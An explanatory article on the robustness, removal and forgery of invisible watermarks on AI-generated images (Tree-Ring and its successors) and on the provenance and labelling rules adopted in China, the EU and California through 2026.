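The replication that found an AUC of 0.463 for rotated Tree-Ring images, against the original 0.935, was a course project by students at Carnegie Mellon University. It is still hard to dismiss, because the students came close to the original results on undistorted and blurred images. Using 5,000 marked and 5,000 unmarked images, they caught 99.6% of undistorted marked images at a 1% false-alarm rate and scored 0.965 after blurring. *Invisible Watermarks* reports that the rotation problem persisted when they moved the mark to another channel, changed the version of Stable Diffusion or changed the sampling method. The students suspect that rotating the pixels does not simply rotate the compressed array.

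Yeh, Yu and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *On the Intrinsic Limited Robustness of Latent-Based Watermarking*. They rotated marked images by 5 to 75 degrees and found that, at a 1% false-alarm threshold, Tree-Ring withstood the rotation but HSQR, a later watermark that replaces the rings with a square pattern like a QR code, did not.

Tree-Ring succeeded without being perfectly invariant. Even a 5-degree turn moved the recovered pattern further from the key, but not far enough to cross the threshold. A stricter threshold leaves less room for such movement, which may partly explain the average of 0.375 in *WAVES*. It cannot explain the students' AUC, which does not depend on a threshold, so that discrepancy remains unresolved.

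In Yeh and colleagues' test, unedited watermarked images had an average distance of 53.7 from the key, and the detector's limit was 77.1. Errors in generation and inversion therefore used up about 70% of the allowed distance, leaving little margin for edits. Raising the number of steps from 50 to 90 lowered the average only to 53.5.

### The case for giving up on noise-based marks

Yeh and colleagues think the problem lies in diffusion itself. They describe each stage by its Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch the difference between two inputs. If ᾱ₀ is the share of signal at the clean end of the noise schedule and ᾱ_T the share at the noisy end, their limits are

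generation: √(ᾱ₀ / ᾱ_T)

inversion: √((1 − ᾱ_T) / (1 − ᾱ₀))

Both exceed 1. For instance, if ᾱ₀ is 0.999 and ᾱ_T is nearly 0, inversion can magnify a difference about 32 times. A small edit to the picture might therefore cause a large error in the recovered noise.

To connect this with detection, let r be the error already present without an edit and R the detector's limit. Let L_out be the stretching factor for the whole path from key to picture, L_back the factor for the path back, and L_edit the factor for the edit. Under the theorem's conditions, the mark is guaranteed to survive if

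(1 + L_edit) · L_out · L_back · r ≤ R

The formula guarantees that the watermark survives certain edits, but the watermark may also survive edits the guarantee doesn't cover. If r, the largest error on unedited images, is about 60 and R is 77, the guarantee covers no edits once L_out · L_back exceeds about 1.3. Tree-Ring still survives many edits in the same paper's experiments, so the formula is too pessimistic to predict which edits will break the watermark.

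Another, stronger part of the argument is that inversion will magnify most differences, with high probability. But the proof assumes an exactly invertible generator and an ideal denoiser, which returns the average of all clean images that could have produced a given noisy one. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions may fail. The proof also assumes that the distribution of noisy images is log-concave, which rules out separate peaks. This last assumption seems doubtful, at least at low noise, for a model that draws both cats and cathedrals.

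They also suggest that, regardless of these details, a stronger key is easier to detect after an edit but makes worse pictures, because it pushes the starting noise further from the kind of noise the model was trained on. This trade-off was already visible with the Zeros key in 2023.

They advise abandoning noise-based marks and returning to post-hoc watermarks, which avoid inversion. This makes sense for a company mainly worried about cropping, rotation and other ordinary edits. But the limit that Saberi and colleagues proved for faint marks still applies when someone deliberately tries to remove the watermark, and in their tests purification defeated every faint post-hoc mark.

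StegaStamp, a post-hoc mark, is a partial answer. It kept a catch rate of 0.943 after regeneration, but it changes the pixels more than the faint marks do and can leave visible artefacts. Yeh and colleagues recommend newer post-hoc methods but don't test them in the paper, so their recommendation rests mostly on the alternative's flaws.

### Forgery

Removing a watermark hides where an AI image came from. Müller and colleagues showed in *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (2024) that an outsider can also add a company's watermark to images the company never made.

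The attack works because diffusion models are similar enough that one can roughly recover the starting noise of an image made by another. A forger doesn't need the company's model or the key, because inverting a marked picture with a different, freely available model gives a rough copy of the starting noise, including the key. The forger can then generate a new picture from that noise, or adjust a real photograph until it inverts to something similar.

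A closer match lowers image quality. In one test on FLUX.1, a newer image generator, more adjustment raised the share of correctly forged bits in a related watermark from 62% to 81%, but reduced SSIM, a measure of similarity to the original photograph, from 0.90 to 0.74.

How well a forgery works depends on both the forger's model and the model used by the company whose watermark is being forged. In *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered 100 photographs using Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the forger's model. Tree-Ring's detector, set to allow one false alarm in a thousand, accepted all of the strongest forgeries when the company used the same model, 83% when it used Stable Diffusion XL, 63% with Stable Diffusion 3 and 14% with FLUX.1.

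Forging a watermark does more harm to provenance than removing one. A missing mark proves little, since many AI images never had one, but a mark that is present is supposed to be good evidence, and forgery makes it unreliable. A forger could add a mark to a genuine photograph of a crime to make it look AI-generated. If each user has a key, an innocent customer could be blamed for an image they didn't make.

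Tree-Ring's tiny P-values offer no protection against forgery, because they mean only that a match is unlikely to be due to chance. The detector also checks about 2% of the noise, so a forger can get nearly all the rest wrong.

### Catching the forgeries

Lee and colleagues propose to use the other 98%. They argue that a forger with the wrong model cannot recover the noise exactly, even with unlimited computing power. Their theorem sets a lower bound on the forger's error that depends on the mismatch between the two models. The formula adds a divergence between probability distributions to a squared error, so it is hard to interpret as a literal minimum, but the measurements support the basic idea.

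For Tree-Ring on Stable Diffusion XL, the mean squared error between the original and recovered noise was 0.405 for genuine images and 1.222 after inversion through the forger's model. The group then compared the direction of the recovered noise with that of the original marked noise. For the altered photographs, this comparison separated forgeries from genuine images with an AUC of 1.000 whenever the two models differed.

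Forgeries are harder to detect when the forger has the company's own model. When both used Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the forger generated new pictures, the AUC was 0.955. Under the bell-curve assumption, a check that wrongly rejected 1% of genuine images would catch only about half of these forgeries. Lee and colleagues consider this case less realistic, but anyone can download an open model such as Stable Diffusion.

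The check by Lee and colleagues is also difficult to use in practice. Tree-Ring draws fresh noise outside the circle for every picture, so to make the comparison the company would have to store the original noise or be able to recreate it, and know which picture the forger had copied. The check needs this reference even though Lee and colleagues present it as needing no stored image features.

### Repairs

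Most successors to Tree-Ring fix one of its flaws. RingID addresses the shortage of keys with more carefully designed patterns in several channels, which make users easier to tell apart, but it does not solve forgery. Its detector accepts an image if either of two channels matches. In Lee and colleagues' test, it accepted all of the strongest forged photographs aimed at Stable Diffusion XL, while Tree-Ring accepted 83%.

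WIND, the method proposed in *Hidden in the Noise*, uses the entire starting noise as the key. This allows many more keys, but searching all of them would be slow. WIND therefore adds a Fourier pattern that identifies a group of noise arrays, and the detector searches only that group.

Other designs are meant to correct rotation and similar edits before detection. SynTag, from 2025, adds modules to Tree-Ring for this purpose. Yeh and colleagues see the need for such modules as further evidence that inversion alone is not robust.

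The PRC watermark uses a pseudorandom code, so nobody without the key can feasibly tell marked images from unmarked ones. This should make it much harder to train a substitute classifier. Lee and colleagues found that it also resisted forgery better than the other marks, except when the forger had the same model as the company.

Combining watermarks is another option, since *WAVES* found different weaknesses in each. The Carnegie Mellon students combined Tree-Ring with StegaStamp and found that the marks interfere with each other. They trained a network to remove StegaStamp before looking for Tree-Ring, but this worked only slightly better than stacking the two marks without it.

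Feizi's group moved from relying on a hidden signal alone to combining it with image search. Its 2024 system, DREW, is for owners who keep a database of their images. The system uses a watermark with error correction to identify which part of the database to search for a match. If the watermark is too damaged to read, the system searches the whole database, so erasing the mark slows the search but does not necessarily defeat it.

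IConMark, which the group proposed in 2025, marks a picture by adding chosen visible concepts, such as particular objects, that a person or a vision model can look for. Purification is less likely to erase an object than a faint pattern. But anyone who learned the list of objects could forge the mark by asking another generator to draw them.

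## From the 2023 pledges to the rules of 2026: what the findings mean for provenance and deepfake policy

Governments began to rely on marks for AI images between the publication of the two Maryland papers. On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI voluntarily promised the White House that they would develop robust provenance records, watermarks or both for AI-generated images and audio. They also promised to develop tools to check whether their own systems had made a given item. The commitments did not define "robust", and they covered only systems introduced after a company had its marking method ready. An executive order that October told the Commerce Department to prepare guidance on marking, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Binding rules have since come from China, the European Union and California.

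### The rules in force

China's rules took effect first, on 1 September 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had issued them that March along with a mandatory technical standard, GB 45438-2025, according to Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025). They apply to AI-generated text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. Companies that offer generation services must add a label that people can notice and a hidden one that software can read. Under the regulator's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), companies must put the hidden label in the file's metadata but are only encouraged to add watermarks.

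The Chinese measures forbid anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or to supply others with the means to do so, as Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China further regulates AI-generated content* (2025) explains. The measures do not say what editing a label must survive. Platforms must also look for the hidden label and tell viewers when they find it. If there is no label but a platform detects other traces of generation, it must describe the content as suspected AI output. That judgement depends on classifier-based detectors, and most of those Ding and colleagues tested on recent generators did no better than chance.

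Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act applies to providers, the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market, including foreign companies whose output people use in the EU. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, providers must make AI-generated audio, images, video and text detectable through machine-readable marks. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only as far as technically feasible. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December 2026 for those already on the market. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover.

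The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) gives more detail. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in another way that they obey the law. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* (2026) reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the Code adequate on 8 and 9 July. By the end of that month, the Commission counted about 190 signatories.

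Signatories must normally give each image both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Together, these must withstand ordinary processing such as compression, cropping, rotation, screenshots, and printing followed by scanning. Signatories must also assess how well their marks resist copying, removal, regeneration and modification by an attacker. The Maryland groups and their successors studied much the same threats, but the overlap is not evidence that their work influenced the Code. The Code refers to "scientific reports" to support its position that no single technique is enough, but doesn't name any in that passage.

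The Code sets no minimum detection rate and no maximum false-alarm rate. Each company decides which attacks are plausible for its product and may use its own benchmarks until recognized ones exist. Two companies could therefore both report that their watermarks are robust after running very different tests.

California's law has changed most recently. The original act passed in 2024, and an amendment moved its start to 2 August 2026. It then covered only services with more than a million monthly visitors or users (Morgan Lewis, *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative*, 2026). A further amendment, SB 1000, became law and took effect on 30 September 2026. It removes the user threshold, so the law now applies to anyone who produces a generative AI system publicly accessible in the state (text published by CalMatters, 2026). There are exceptions for some video games and, until 2029,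 for assistive technology.

These providers must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, but not in text. It must identify the company and the system, give the time of creation or alteration, include a unique identifier, and state whether the system created or altered the content. Small changes such as cropping or adjusting brightness do not require a disclosure. Each violation costs $5,000, and each day counts as a separate violation.

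California's wording on robustness is the strictest of the three. The disclosure must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with", again to the extent technically feasible. The Maryland results suggest that few if any known image watermarks would meet that standard if it were read literally. In the 2024 removal contest, the best teams erased at least 89% of the marks on average, and TRAILS's *UMD Researchers Organize NeurIPS Competition to Improve AI Watermarks* (2025) reports that most of the eight watermarking pipelines were not robust enough against them. The feasibility clause makes the law possible to obey, but it gives a court little basis for judging compliance unless someone specifies the attacks, the false-alarm rate and the share of marks that must survive.

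*California AI Transparency Act* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 1000, describes watermarking as in its infancy and says that screenshots, compression and photo editors can remove marks relatively easily. That is too pessimistic about compression. In *WAVES*, Tree-Ring's detector still detected the watermark in 93% of compressed images, and StegaStamp's did so in nearly all of them. Deliberate attacks are the harder problem. The analysis cites neither of the 2023 Maryland papers.

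### How much a flag is worth

According to the Code's glossary, false positives can reduce trust in a marking technique. These errors matter most when marked images are rare. Suppose a platform checks 1,000,000 images, 10,000 of them watermarked. Its detector performs as Tree-Ring's did on average in 2023, catching 69.4% of marked images at a 1% false-positive rate. It would flag 6,940 marked images and 9,900 unmarked ones, so only 41% of the flagged images would be watermarked.

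With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the detector would raise 990 false flags. If it still caught 6,940 marked images, about 88% of its flags would be right. But a stricter threshold can lower the catch rate. In *WAVES*, which used the 0.1% setting, Tree-Ring's detector caught only 33% of cropped images. At that catch rate, 77% of the flags would be right, but the detector would miss about 6,700 of the 10,000 marked images.

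The unflagged images are hard to interpret too. If 100,000 of the unmarked images came from AI systems that add no watermark, about 99,000 of them would pass without a flag at the 1% setting, along with the 3,060 marked images that the detector missed. In this case, getting more generators to add watermarks would help far more than improving the detector.

### What a mark can prove

The European Commission's (2026) guidelines on Article 50 say that marking is meant to help people distinguish AI-made content from other content and verify its origin. A missing mark does not show whether content is AI-made or where it came from. SB 1000 dropped the requirement to offer users a visible label. Josh Becker, the senator behind the bill, worried that visible labels would lead people to assume that everything unlabelled is authentic. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy objected to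 the change, saying that such labels are the easiest way for consumers to see where content came from.

California is trying to reduce the number of generators that add no marks. From January 2027, the *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) will bar websites that offer AI models for download from knowingly providing systems that fail to add the required disclosures. The rule will not affect models that people have already downloaded, and anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can skip the marking step.

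A watermark may be forged. Müller and colleagues needed a second diffusion model for this, but the Assembly committee describes a simpler method, in which someone gives a real photograph to an AI system that returns it essentially unchanged but with the system's watermark. The watermark is genuine, because the system did process the photograph, yet a viewer may conclude that the event it shows never happened. The requirement to record whether a system created or altered an image could help if the system records this correctly and the checking tool shows it clearly. The EU Code makes recording the type of alteration optional.

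### What signed metadata and watermarks add

C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, attaches a signed record to a file. The software that makes or edits an image records its actions, computes a hash (a short string derived from the file's contents), and signs both with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If the contents change afterwards, the hash no longer matches. IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for news organizations, concludes that C2PA is the only technology that meets the Code's criteria for signed metadata.

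The false-alarm arithmetic above hardly applies to signed metadata, because a valid signature does not appear by chance. However, signed metadata is easy to lose in a screenshot, and it shows only who signed the record, so a viewer still has to trust the signer. The Code also relaxes its rules on protecting private keys when a system runs locally and cannot store them securely. Someone who extracts such a key could sign false records.

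Google's SynthID hides a signal in the image itself, so it can survive a screenshot that removes the metadata. But the absence of a SynthID mark does not show whether an image was made with a generator from a company that does not use SynthID. Neither the 2023 Maryland paper nor *WAVES* tested SynthID, so their detection rates should not be used as estimates of SynthID's. Saberi and colleagues' theorem does apply to SynthID, as it does to every watermark.

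Combining metadata with a watermark helps when a file loses its metadata by accident, since the watermark may survive. It helps less against an attacker, who can easily delete the metadata and then has only the watermark to defeat. The Code also allows companies to keep fingerprints or logs of what their systems produce, as long as they do not rely on these alone. Feizi's group uses a similar idea in DREW, its image-search system, and stored records could also support Lee and colleagues' check for forgeries. Keeping logs reduces privacy, and the Code requires limits on how long companies keep them.

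### Who gets to check

The EU Code and California's law both require free tools that let the public check content. This removes a drawback of Tree-Ring, whose watermark only the model's owner can detect. Under the Code, a user can also download a signed copy of the result, which a newspaper could show to its readers or a court.

A public detector also gives attackers the kind of feedback that teams had in the removal contest. Tree-Ring uses the same secret pattern to add the mark and to find it, so releasing the detector as software could give the pattern away. Signed metadata does not have this problem, because the public key that checks a signature cannot create one. Running the Tree-Ring detector as an online service can keep the pattern secret and limit how many images each person submits. The Code encourages such limits, and SB 1000 permits reasonable restrictions on access.

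But the Code also gives journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers and civil society groups unlimited free access, so companies will need some way to tell these users from attackers posing as them. Even honest users still depend on each company's service, and may have to try several to find the right one. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. In California, large platforms must let users inspect provenance information from January 2027, and new cameras and other recording devices will begin adding it in 2028, according to the Office of Senator Josh Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026).

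### Are imperfect marks worth having?

Feizi told *Wired* in October 2023 that no watermarks were reliable at that point and that his group had broken all of them. In the same article, Goldstein accepted that sophisticated people would always be able to evade detection, but thought it was fine for a system to catch only some fakes. The two views are compatible because Feizi's tests involved attackers who set out to defeat the watermark, while Goldstein was also thinking of people who make no serious attempt to evade detection.

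The evidence supports Goldstein on careless users. In 2023, Tree-Ring's detector caught essentially every unedited watermarked image. Someone who makes a picture with a commercial app and posts it without editing it will probably leave the watermark intact. A platform could then label the picture automatically, even if a skilled attacker could have removed the watermark. None of the robustness tests measures how much deception comes from careless users.

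Watermarks can also make deception harder. Purification damages the picture, and the winning teams in the removal contest had to tailor their attacks to particular watermarks. Removal becomes easier once someone packages an attack as a tool anyone can use. China prohibits supplying such tools for malicious use, and signatories to the EU Code promise not to market them, but neither measure does much to stop people from posting code anonymously online.

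### Rules that need no watermark

Some laws target the harm a deepfake does. The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI-made ones. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Both rules apply even if the image never had a watermark or someone has erased it.

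In the EU, an amendment to the AI Act prohibits the AI systems themselves if they generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It fills part of a gap in Article 50, which requires visible labels on deepfakes only from people and organizations that use AI professionally. Someone who makes a deepfake of an acquaintance and posts it for personal reasons has no duty under the AI Act to label it.

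Laws about harmful content have their own difficulties, especially when they restrict political speech. In 2024 California passed a law requiring large platforms to remove or label certain election deepfakes and another prohibiting people from distributing some deceptively altered election material. Legal challenges have blocked both, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.
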